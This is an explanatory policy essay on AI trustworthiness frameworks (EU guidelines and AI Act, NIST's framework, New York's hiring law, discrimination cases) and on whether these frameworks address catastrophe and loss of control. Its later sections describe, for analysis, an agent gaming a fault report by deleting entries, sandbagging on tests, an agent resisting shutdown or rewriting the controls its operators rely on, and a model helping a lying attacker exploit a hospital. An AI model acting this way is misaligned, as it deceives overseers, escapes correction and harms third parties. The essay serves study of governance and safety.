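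Smuha replies that the Commission had asked the group for non-binding guidelines and that expert groups cannot make binding law anyway. The guidelines state that they are not a substitute for regulation. In June 2019 the group did recommend that the EU consider compulsory traceability, auditing and advance oversight for AI systems with a significant effect on people's lives. Access Now is a digital rights organisation whose policy manager was in the group. Its *European Union* criticised the recommendations for promoting the spread of AI too eagerly, but welcomed their call for a ban on mass scoring of citizens and for criteria to define red lines.

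The Commission was slow to take this up. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, two ethicists from the group complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts in its White Paper of February 2020. But the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act became law in 2024. If companies hoped that the guidelines would prevent legislation, they were wrong. The guidelines may have delayed it, but nobody can say how soon the Commission would have acted without them.

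Some of the red lines reappeared in the Act. Since February 2025 it has banned certain kinds of social scoring and restricted the police's use of live facial recognition in public places. It also requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. It exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it does not cover autonomous weapons.

The charge that industry writes its own rules therefore applies to both the lists and the threshold policies, and critics made it against the lists four years before any company had published a threshold policy. It applies less strongly to the lists, because the European group included a consumer organisation and several academics, and outsiders could comment on its draft. A company writing a threshold policy can choose whom to consult and doesn't have to consult anyone.

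Industry had more influence over the self-assessment checklist that followed the guidelines. Bonefeld-Dahl was co-rapporteur for it, and DIGITALEUROPE's *High-Level Expert Group unveils new tool for responsible AI* (2020) claims the association was "instrumental" in developing it. Companies thus helped write the questions they then answered about their own products.

A public process does not remove the problem for thresholds either. Thirteen experts drafted the EU Code of Practice, with comments from about 1,000 participants. But Euronews (2025) reports that an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that model developers were invited to dedicated workshops with the working group chairs and had more access than others.

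### From voluntary properties to legal duties

The charge that trustworthiness lists cannot be enforced is true of the voluntary ones. A company that ignores the European guidelines or NIST's framework breaks no law by doing so. The same applies to the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Governments first adopted these principles in May 2019. The OECD can report on its members' progress, but it cannot fine a company.

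A legislature can change this by turning the properties into duties, as the EU did for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, mark exams or assess whether a person is creditworthy, so our bank's lending model is one of them. Most of the seven requirements have a counterpart in the Act, but the match is uneven:

| Requirement in the guidelines | What the AI Act asks of a high-risk system's provider |
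|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override its output and stop it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Use suitable, well-managed data; privacy itself is mainly a matter for data protection law |
| Transparency | Give the system's users instructions that let them interpret its output |
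| Non-discrimination and fairness | Examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and act on them |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No equivalent duty; the Act encourages voluntary codes |
| Accountability | Manage risks throughout the system's life, document the design and keep automatic logs |

The provider must also show that the system complies before selling it or putting it into use. For most of the listed uses, including credit and employment, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Unlike with the 2020 checklist, a public authority can later demand the documents, order corrections or take the system off the market. Companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking these duties, and up to €35 million or 7% for using AI in a way that the Act bans. The limit is the higher of the two figures, or the lower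 for small companies.

These penalties are as serious as those facing developers of general-purpose models, but nobody can yet say how well they work for high-risk systems. The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

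The sixteen-month delay can exempt some systems for longer than sixteen months. In general, the duties do not apply to a private company's system that is already on the market when they begin, unless someone later significantly changes its design. A bank that introduces a lending model in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting them. The postponement was reasonable because the technical standards were late, but it also means that Europe has no record of enforcement that could confirm or refute the charge.

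### New York City's hiring law

Better evidence comes from a much narrower law, New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated tools that employers use to choose candidates for jobs or promotions. The city has enforced it since July 2023. Its main requirements are that an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year, and that the employer publishes a summary of the results and tells candidates it uses the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

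For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. The students found audit summaries from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

These figures do not prove widespread noncompliance, because the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to override other conclusions. Employers do not have to publish an audit if they use no such tool, or if their recruiters glance at the score and then decide for themselves. The 18 published audits would represent 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers were using covered tools, but 9% if 200 were.

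Outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered and need not tell anyone if it decides the tool isn't. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which a missing notice could mean that the employer broke the law or that the law did not apply. A job applicant could not find out which, though an official with access to the employer's records could.

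The city did little to find out either. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible department had received only two complaints about such tools in the first two years. Applicants may not have known they could complain, and three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

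The 17 cases are rightly called "potential", since the auditors also could not always establish whether a tool was covered. But the department found only 1 at the same companies, which suggests that it had not looked hard. The vagueness of fairness had little to do with this failure, because the city had chosen a specific measure, the impact ratio. This divides the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 30% of one group and 60% of another, the ratio is 0.5. An auditor can calculate this easily once the employer provides the data.

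Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied and may keep using the tool. But it has also given rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit under other laws. An employer whose audit goes badly may well decide that a $500 fine is the cheaper risk, so the weak penalty and the lack of a minimum ratio together discourage the most useful disclosures.

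In May 2026, Colorado repealed a discrimination law that would have tested a stronger approach. The law would have let companies cite compliance with NIST's voluntary framework as part of a legal defence. Its replacement is easier to enforce, because a regulator can more easily check whether a bank explained a rejection to a borrower on time than whether it took reasonable care to prevent discrimination. But a bank could meet every duty in the new law and still use a discriminatory model, which the borrower would have to challenge under older law.

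### Older laws that need no list

Older laws have already been applied to AI systems several times. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a case brought by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The agency alleged that the company's software automatically rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because they were women aged 55 or over or men aged 60 or over. The software applied a simple age limit, so the case is little guide to models that learn subtler patterns, but it does show that a 1967 law still binds employers who leave rejections to software.

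A settlement in Massachusetts is closer to our bank's situation. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million after the state's attorney general accused it of breaking consumer protection and fair lending laws. Its lending model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The state also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. The state did not need a law specifically about AI. The settlement made the lender change its practices, although it is not a court's finding.

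European courts have similarly enforced transparency through data protection law. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian woman was entitled to an explanation of how an automated credit check had used her data. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing about €10 a month because of the check. The court said a complicated formula was not enough of an explanation. If the credit agency claimed that explaining would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to an authority or court, which would weigh her interests against the agency's. The guidelines leave such conflicts to the organisation using the system.

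Regulators can also stop the use of a system. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The agency said the system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, more often in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The FTC relied on its long-standing power to act against unfair business practices.

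These cases are strong evidence against the claim that properties such as fairness and transparency are inherently unenforceable. Courts have spent decades defining words like "unfair" and "discriminatory" case by case. In American employment law, for example, a large gap in selection rates between groups can require an employer to show that its selection method is necessary for the job. The law specifies which gap the employer must justify, though it does not resolve the mathematical conflict between definitions of fairness.

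Protection under older law still depends on who is willing to bring a case. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about policies that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate, and most disputes over learned models are of this kind. States and private citizens can still sue. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed a claim against Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, to go ahead on behalf of applicants across the country. The plaintiffs say the software disadvantages applicants over 40. Workday denies that it discriminates, and the judge did not decide the question.

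The victims also have to find out what happened to them. The iTutorGroup case began when a rejected applicant applied again with the same details and a later date of birth, and was offered an interview. Few people would think of trying this, and the result would reveal nothing about a model that combines hundreds of facts. Compulsory logs and bias tests would give rejected applicants and regulators better evidence, but in the EU, providers of hiring and lending systems do not have to produce them until December 2027.

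## Do trustworthiness lists miss catastrophe and loss of control?

Safety researchers say the usual trustworthiness lists leave out the worst dangers, which matters because regulators who enforce a list can enforce only what is on it. A system could be accurate, fair, private and well documented and still help someone attack a power grid, or it could keep running after its operators try to stop it.

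The clearest record of this criticism is in comments that safety researchers sent to NIST in 2021 and 2022, while the agency was writing its framework. The researchers specified the changes they wanted, so readers can compare their requests with the final text.

### What safety researchers asked for

NIST began work on its framework in 2021 by asking the public what makes an AI system trustworthy. It suggested several characteristics, including the mitigation of "harmful outcomes from misuse of the AI". Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied that the framework should explicitly consider catastrophic risks to society. He named three sources of these risks: AI in critical infrastructure, the most advanced general-purpose models, and deliberate misuse.

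Baum recommended that NIST define risk as expected harm and count the consequences for society as well as the organisation. Counting only the organisation's losses can greatly understate the risk. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing €100 billion of damage, so the expected harm is €100 million. If its developer is worth €1 billion and can't lose more than that, the developer's own expected loss is only €1 million. Baum accepted that many developers could not estimate the probabilities of new or rare events well, and suggested that they might be better at assessing the factors that raise or lower those probabilities.

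In December 2021 NIST published a concept paper with a passage on catastrophic risks to society. The passage recommended managing the combined risk from unlikely but severe effects, and mentioned the need to align "ever more powerful advanced AI systems". The first full draft, published in March 2022, omitted the passage, and three groups asked NIST to put it back.

In *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Schuett and Anderljung (2022) of the Centre for the Governance of AI asked NIST for a separate characteristic called "Misuse/Abuse". They pointed out that a system for discovering drugs, for example, could identify new toxins. They also wanted alignment with human values and intentions to be a guiding principle, because AI systems often find ways to maximise their reward that their designers did not intend. They thought organisations could act on this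 most easily by aligning systems with the intentions of users or operators, since human values are harder to turn into instructions.

Schuett and Anderljung noted that NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment already had a "catastrophic" level. But an event can reach that level by causing a major financial loss to one organisation, so its inclusion doesn't show that NIST had a method for assessing disasters on the scale that worries safety researchers.

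In *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) at the University of California, Berkeley, raised concerns about the draft's references to a single "intended use". They argued that a general-purpose model has many uses, and that developers should identify them partly so that they can forbid the dangerous ones. They also asked NIST for examples of risk thresholds.

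The Future of Life Institute wanted NIST to describe a class of unacceptable risks and give clear guidance on when to stop developing a system. It also asked NIST to tell organisations not to subtract a system's expected harms from its expected benefits. The dangers it listed included "latent" ones, which hardly appear in training or at release but emerge when people find new uses for a system or when a larger version gains new abilities.

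### What the final text contains

NIST released the framework in January 2023. The table compares the main requests with the result.

| Request | The framework of January 2023 |
|---|---|
| Restore the passage on catastrophic risk | One mention of catastrophic risks, in a sentence about when to stop; no advice on combining unlikely but severe effects |
| Define risk by probability and consequences, including harm to society | Included |
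| Make misuse a characteristic of its own | Not included; the words "abuse or misuse" appear in brackets under resilience |
| Make alignment with human values and intentions a guiding principle | Not included |
| Describe unacceptable risks and when to stop | Three examples of unacceptable risk, with advice to stop; no list of forbidden systems |
| Keep harms and benefits separate | Not included; the decision to deploy should take account of risks, costs and benefits together |
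| Give examples of risk thresholds | Not included; organisations define their own risk tolerance where no guidelines exist |
| Consider many uses instead of one | Mostly included; organisations should record a system's purposes and anticipate risks beyond its intended use |

The bracketed words on misuse nearly match those Barrett and colleagues had proposed, so the comments probably had some influence. But NIST itself had suggested misuse as one of the characteristics in 2021, and it ended up as a phrase within another characteristic.

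Most importantly, NIST advises that if a system presents unacceptable risks, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage them. Its three examples are imminent significant harm, severe harm already occurring, and the presence of catastrophic risks. The framework therefore includes a condition for stopping, although it appears in a passage on setting priorities and not in the list of seven characteristics. The condition also covers both sides' concerns. A chatbot that was driving its users into crisis could meet the second example, and a model that could help build a biological weapon could meet the third.

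But this trigger is hard to apply, because almost any frontier model carries some chance of contributing to a catastrophe. The advice therefore means either that every developer should stop or that the risk must reach some level before it counts as "present". NIST does not specify that level. It also concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" where people have not settled how much risk is tolerable. Governments have not agreed how much catastrophic AI risk to tolerate, so the framework may not yet work for the risk on which the safety researchers wanted guidance.

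The Future of Life Institute was one of the groups that had wanted more on catastrophe in NIST's framework, but it still considered the result useful as a general guide. Its *Statement Regarding the Release of NIST's AI RMF* (2023) called the framework a "global public good" two months before the institute published its letter asking for a pause in AI development. The institute's main reservation was that organisations would need incentives to use the framework, such as cheaper insurance or an advantage in bidding for government contracts.

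NIST went further on weapons in July 2024, when it published a supplement, or "profile", for generative AI. The summary *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* lists the profile's twelve risks. The first is information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another is information security, which includes the danger that a model will make cyberattacks easier. Loss of control is not on the list. NIST gave the safety researchers much of what they wanted on misuse, but less on alignment. In Europe, the expert group had considered a section on long-term dangers and removed it.

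### A reliable tool also works for attackers

These omissions could be drafting oversights that a later edition could correct. A deeper objection is that a list of good properties is the wrong kind of tool for preventing catastrophe, partly because assessors usually judge those properties by how well a system does its intended job.

NIST's definitions encourage this. A system is valid if there is evidence that it meets the requirements for "a specific intended use", and reliable if it works correctly under the expected conditions. These definitions suit our bank, whose model does little except assess loans. But a general-purpose model will do many jobs its developer did not intend, and reliability makes it more useful for the harmful ones too.

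Suppose a cyberattack requires ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the attack succeeds about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If the model improves to 95% per step, the attack succeeds about 60% of the time. The same improvement would also raise the model's reliability score.

Suppose a company sells a model for writing and repairing software, and an assessor gives the model high marks on all seven of NIST's characteristics. An attacker with no training then asks the model for help, claiming to be checking his own hospital's security. The model finds a flaw in the hospital's software, writes a program to exploit it and explains how to use the program.

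| Characteristic | Why the model scores well | How this affects the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Its code nearly always works | His program works too |
| Safe | Its code endangered nobody in tests with ordinary customers | No effect, because the tests did not include people like him |
| Secure and resilient | Thieves cannot copy it, and false data does not corrupt it | The service is available when he needs it |
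| Accountable and transparent | The company publishes what the model can do and who is responsible for it | He knows what to ask for |
| Explainable and interpretable | It gives clear reasons for every line of code | He learns enough to adapt the program |
| Privacy-enhanced | The company deletes conversations after a day | Investigators find no record of his |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | It helps beginners as well as experts, in many languages | His lack of training matters less |

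The attack does not show that the scores were wrong. Several qualities that make the model good for honest customers also make it more useful to the attacker, and customer privacy protections make him harder to trace.

Two of the characteristics could cover the problem if the assessor read them broadly. Resilience fits better because it expressly covers abuse and misuse of a model. But most of NIST's text on security and resilience is about harm to the AI system itself, such as stolen models and poisoned data, and this model worked as its developer built it. The other is safety, which requires that a system not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". The model would have to fail if the developer defined those conditions to include people who lie about their purpose, but it could pass if the developer considered only honest programmers.

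The procedure in the second half of the framework is more likely to help. It advises organisations to estimate the harm a system could do to society, including outside its intended use, and then decide whether to go ahead. A developer who followed this advice carefully would probably think of the attacker, but one who only scored the seven characteristics could easily miss him.

NIST's more recent work on cybersecurity addresses the problem from the defender's side. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* describes an area called "Thwart", which covers resilience against attacks that use AI. This would help the hospital train its staff and automate its defences, but it does not test whether the company should have sold the model.

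A threshold policy uses a more relevant measure, which is how much the model improves an unskilled attacker's chances. If the model helps a great deal, the company has to add safeguards. If the help falls just short of the threshold, the policy requires nothing, even though the hospital is no better off. A characteristic for misuse would have given the assessor a reason to mark the model down in either case, so it could cover harms that are serious but too small for a threshold policy.

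### Good behaviour in tests

Assessors also have to infer most properties from how a system behaves in tests. NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in the real world. Testers can narrow this gap for ordinary software by making tests more realistic, but safety researchers worry that this may not be enough for an AI system that has learned a goal of its own.

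Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, distinguish two ways an AI system can end up pursuing the wrong goal. In goal misspecification, developers describe what they want imprecisely, and the system satisfies the description in a way they did not intend. In goal misgeneralisation, the developers may have described their aim perfectly, but the system learns a different one that produces the same behaviour throughout training and safety testing, so the difference appears only after release.

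Suppose our software company trains an agent to repair faults. It rewards the agent whenever a report on the program shows no faults, and the agent cannot edit the report. During training, an agent that aims to repair faults will behave the same way as one that aims to empty the report, because repairing the faults is the only way to empty it. If a customer later lets the agent edit files, including the report, the first agent would keep repairing faults, while the second might delete the entries in the report.

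More tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3% (3 divided by the number of tests). But this holds only if the tests have the same mix of situations that the system will face in use. If no test gave the agent access to the report, we can't infer from a perfect result what it would do with that access.

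This seriously limits any claim that a system has proved trustworthy, but it also affects capability thresholds, since a model may do worse in a test than it could in use. Researchers call this sandbagging when it is deliberate or strategic. A threshold policy has some advantage, because its testers try to draw out the most dangerous thing a model can do, and its safeguards apply even if the model has behaved well so far. But the safeguards still depend on a test having revealed the ability. It is therefore inconsistent for safety researchers to reject trustworthiness lists on the grounds that tests are fallible while relying on tests to detect when a model has become dangerous.

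Bengio and colleagues would prefer a system whose safety depended less on observed good behaviour. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events without pursuing goals in the world. It could estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold. They describe such a system as "trustworthy and safe by design", but the proposal is still a research plan, and someone would still have to set the threshold.

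### Weighing without a stopping point

Another objection is that trustworthiness is a matter of balance, so an organisation can always find something to weigh against a concern. NIST advises organisations to balance the seven characteristics according to how they will use a system, and to consider the system's risks alongside its benefits.

Suppose our software company estimates that its next model will bring benefits of €2 billion and has a 1% chance of causing €100 billion of damage. The expected damage is €1 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the company releases the model. A regulator might instead forbid any model with more than a 0.1% chance of causing that much damage. The company then could not release the model even if the expected benefits rose to €20 billion. Such a rule is close to what the Future of Life Institute wanted when it asked NIST to keep harms and benefits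 separate. It protects people who would bear much of the damage but receive little of the benefit.

There are also good reasons to weigh risks against benefits. A fixed limit can block a system that would save more lives than it endangered, and NIST warns that trying to eliminate every risk wastes resources that organisations could use on larger ones. Weighing usually makes sense when the possible harm is moderate and reversible. It is much riskier when the harm is catastrophic, because nobody can correct the decision afterwards and a small error in the estimated probability can reverse it. In the example, the company would release the model if it thought the chance of disaster was 1.9% but not if it thought the chance was 2.1%, and nobody can estimate such a probability that precisely.

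The objection also overstates how freely NIST lets organisations trade one property for another. NIST says that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics, and that a highly secure but unfair system is undesirable. Under the framework's measurement guidance, a developer should demonstrate before deployment that a system is safe, that its remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that it can fail safely. Together with the advice to stop when risks are unacceptable, this amounts to a safety requirement that good scores on other properties cannot override, although the organisation itself decides how much risk is acceptable.

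### Does human oversight cover loss of control?

Defenders of the lists can argue that the lists already cover loss of control in other words, because an operator who can always oversee, modify and shut down a system has not lost control of it. Human oversight is the first requirement in the European guidelines. NIST's description of safety includes the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended behaviour, and NIST elsewhere advises organisations to assign responsibility for deactivating such systems.

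This reply is right about the aim, but an assessor could check it in two ways. The easy check is to confirm that there is an off switch, that a trained employee is responsible for it and that it works when the employee presses it. The hard check is to find out whether the switch would still work if the system had a reason to prevent its use. Bengio and colleagues argue that even a harmless goal can give an agent such a reason, because an agent cannot achieve its goal once it is switched off. The easy check would be enough for our bank's lending model, which has no means of resisting, but only the hard check would provide much reassurance about an agent that can write software and copy files.

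The same weakness can appear in documents that deal with agents directly. In 2026 the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley extended NIST's framework to cover AI agents, including the risks that they subvert oversight, copy themselves or collude with each other. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) praises the document for identifying real risks, but objects that its controls assume that the problem they are supposed to address won't arise. A rule that an operator must be able to stop an agent is of little use if the agent can change the settings the operator relies on.

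Oversight can also fail simply because people are slow to notice what agents are doing or to act on it. This happened in the incidents of 2026, though people were eventually able to stop the agents. A thorough assessment of human oversight would have examined who was watching and how quickly they could react. The existing lists are therefore useful against temporary, local failures of control, the only kind seen so far. Both the lists and threshold policies offer much weaker protection against a system that actively resists correction, because nobody has a proven method of controlling one.

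### Berkeley's extension for general-purpose models

Some of the researchers who had criticised the draft wrote the guidance they thought it lacked. While NIST was still working on the framework, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) drafted advice on catastrophic risks to accompany it in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*. A fuller supplement for general-purpose models followed in 2023. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) updated that supplement in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, adding material on sandbagging, manipulation and models' awareness of their own situation.

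The profile keeps NIST's structure and adds detail where the safety researchers thought the original was thin. Its minimum steps include the following:

- Set risk tolerances that rule out unacceptable risks. The profile quotes NIST's advice to stop as an example.
- Identify foreseeable misuse and abuse, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
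- Have testers probe a model for dangerous abilities, and keep track of important risks that nobody can yet measure.
- Decide whether to proceed before each major stage of development or investment, and not only before release.

Before the attacker could use our coding model, these steps would have required its developer to consider people like the attacker, test how much the model could help them, compare the result with a limit and decide whether to continue. A company does something very similar under a threshold policy, so a framework built around trustworthiness can evidently contain the same safeguards.

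The profile also covers a broader range of harms than any of the company policies with capability thresholds, which ethics scholars criticise as too narrow. Its factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic harm include weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but also "correlated bias and discrimination", in which many systems treat the same people unfairly at once. Under the profile, developers should also consider effects on fundamental rights and vulnerable groups.

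The profile has two familiar weaknesses, which are that it is voluntary and that the developer chooses the risk tolerance. Barrett and colleagues wrote it mainly for the developers of the largest models, who already have their own policies, so a company might adopt the parts it likes and ignore the rest. The profile is good evidence that a framework can cover catastrophe, but not that companies will follow it.

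### How older industries handled catastrophe

Engineers dealt with catastrophic hazards long before anyone proposed capability thresholds for AI. In the nuclear industry, as Khlaaf and Myers West describe it, public authorities choose a tolerable level of risk and engineers show that a plant meets it. The engineers are assessing safety, which is on every trustworthiness list. Safety works as a requirement here because it is tied to a particular hazard and a numerical limit.

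This is a strong reply to the claim that a property such as "safe" is inherently too loose to address catastrophes. NIST itself recommends learning from safety practice in transport and health care. A list that required developers to keep the probability of a specified disaster below a set figure would be stricter than any current threshold policy.

Capability thresholds are therefore not the only way to deal with catastrophe. But the older method is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, for the same reasons that limit the comparison with relief valves. Something like thresholds may be necessary until estimates of risk improve.

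### Is the fault in the lists or in the idea of a list?

The lists as written are flawed because they omit misuse. Developers can measure a model's resistance to misuse, for example by counting how often it helps testers who pose as attackers. NIST could make it an eighth characteristic without changing anything else. Controllability could be a ninth, although assessors would find it much harder to verify.

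The lack of a stopping point is partly a fault in the idea of a trustworthiness list. A list of properties describes a good system but does not specify what to do about a bad one, and adding properties cannot change that. Someone has to attach a rule, such as the advice to stop in NIST's framework or the bans in the EU's AI Act. A list also measures how well a system does its work, while some catastrophic risks come from work that nobody should be able to get done so easily. Barrett and colleagues' profile reflects this by keeping factors that could lead to catastrophe separate from the trustworthiness characteristics. The critics who did most to extend NIST's framework improved it mainly by adding tests and decisions around the list.

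NIST could make similar changes in its current revision of the framework, though the deletions the White House ordered would not help fill the gap on catastrophe or loss of control. On its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, NIST also announces an April 2026 concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, one of the three sources of catastrophic risk Baum named in 2021. The profile is for operators of infrastructure that uses AI, so it may make a power grid safer to run with AI without affecting what frontier model developers build.
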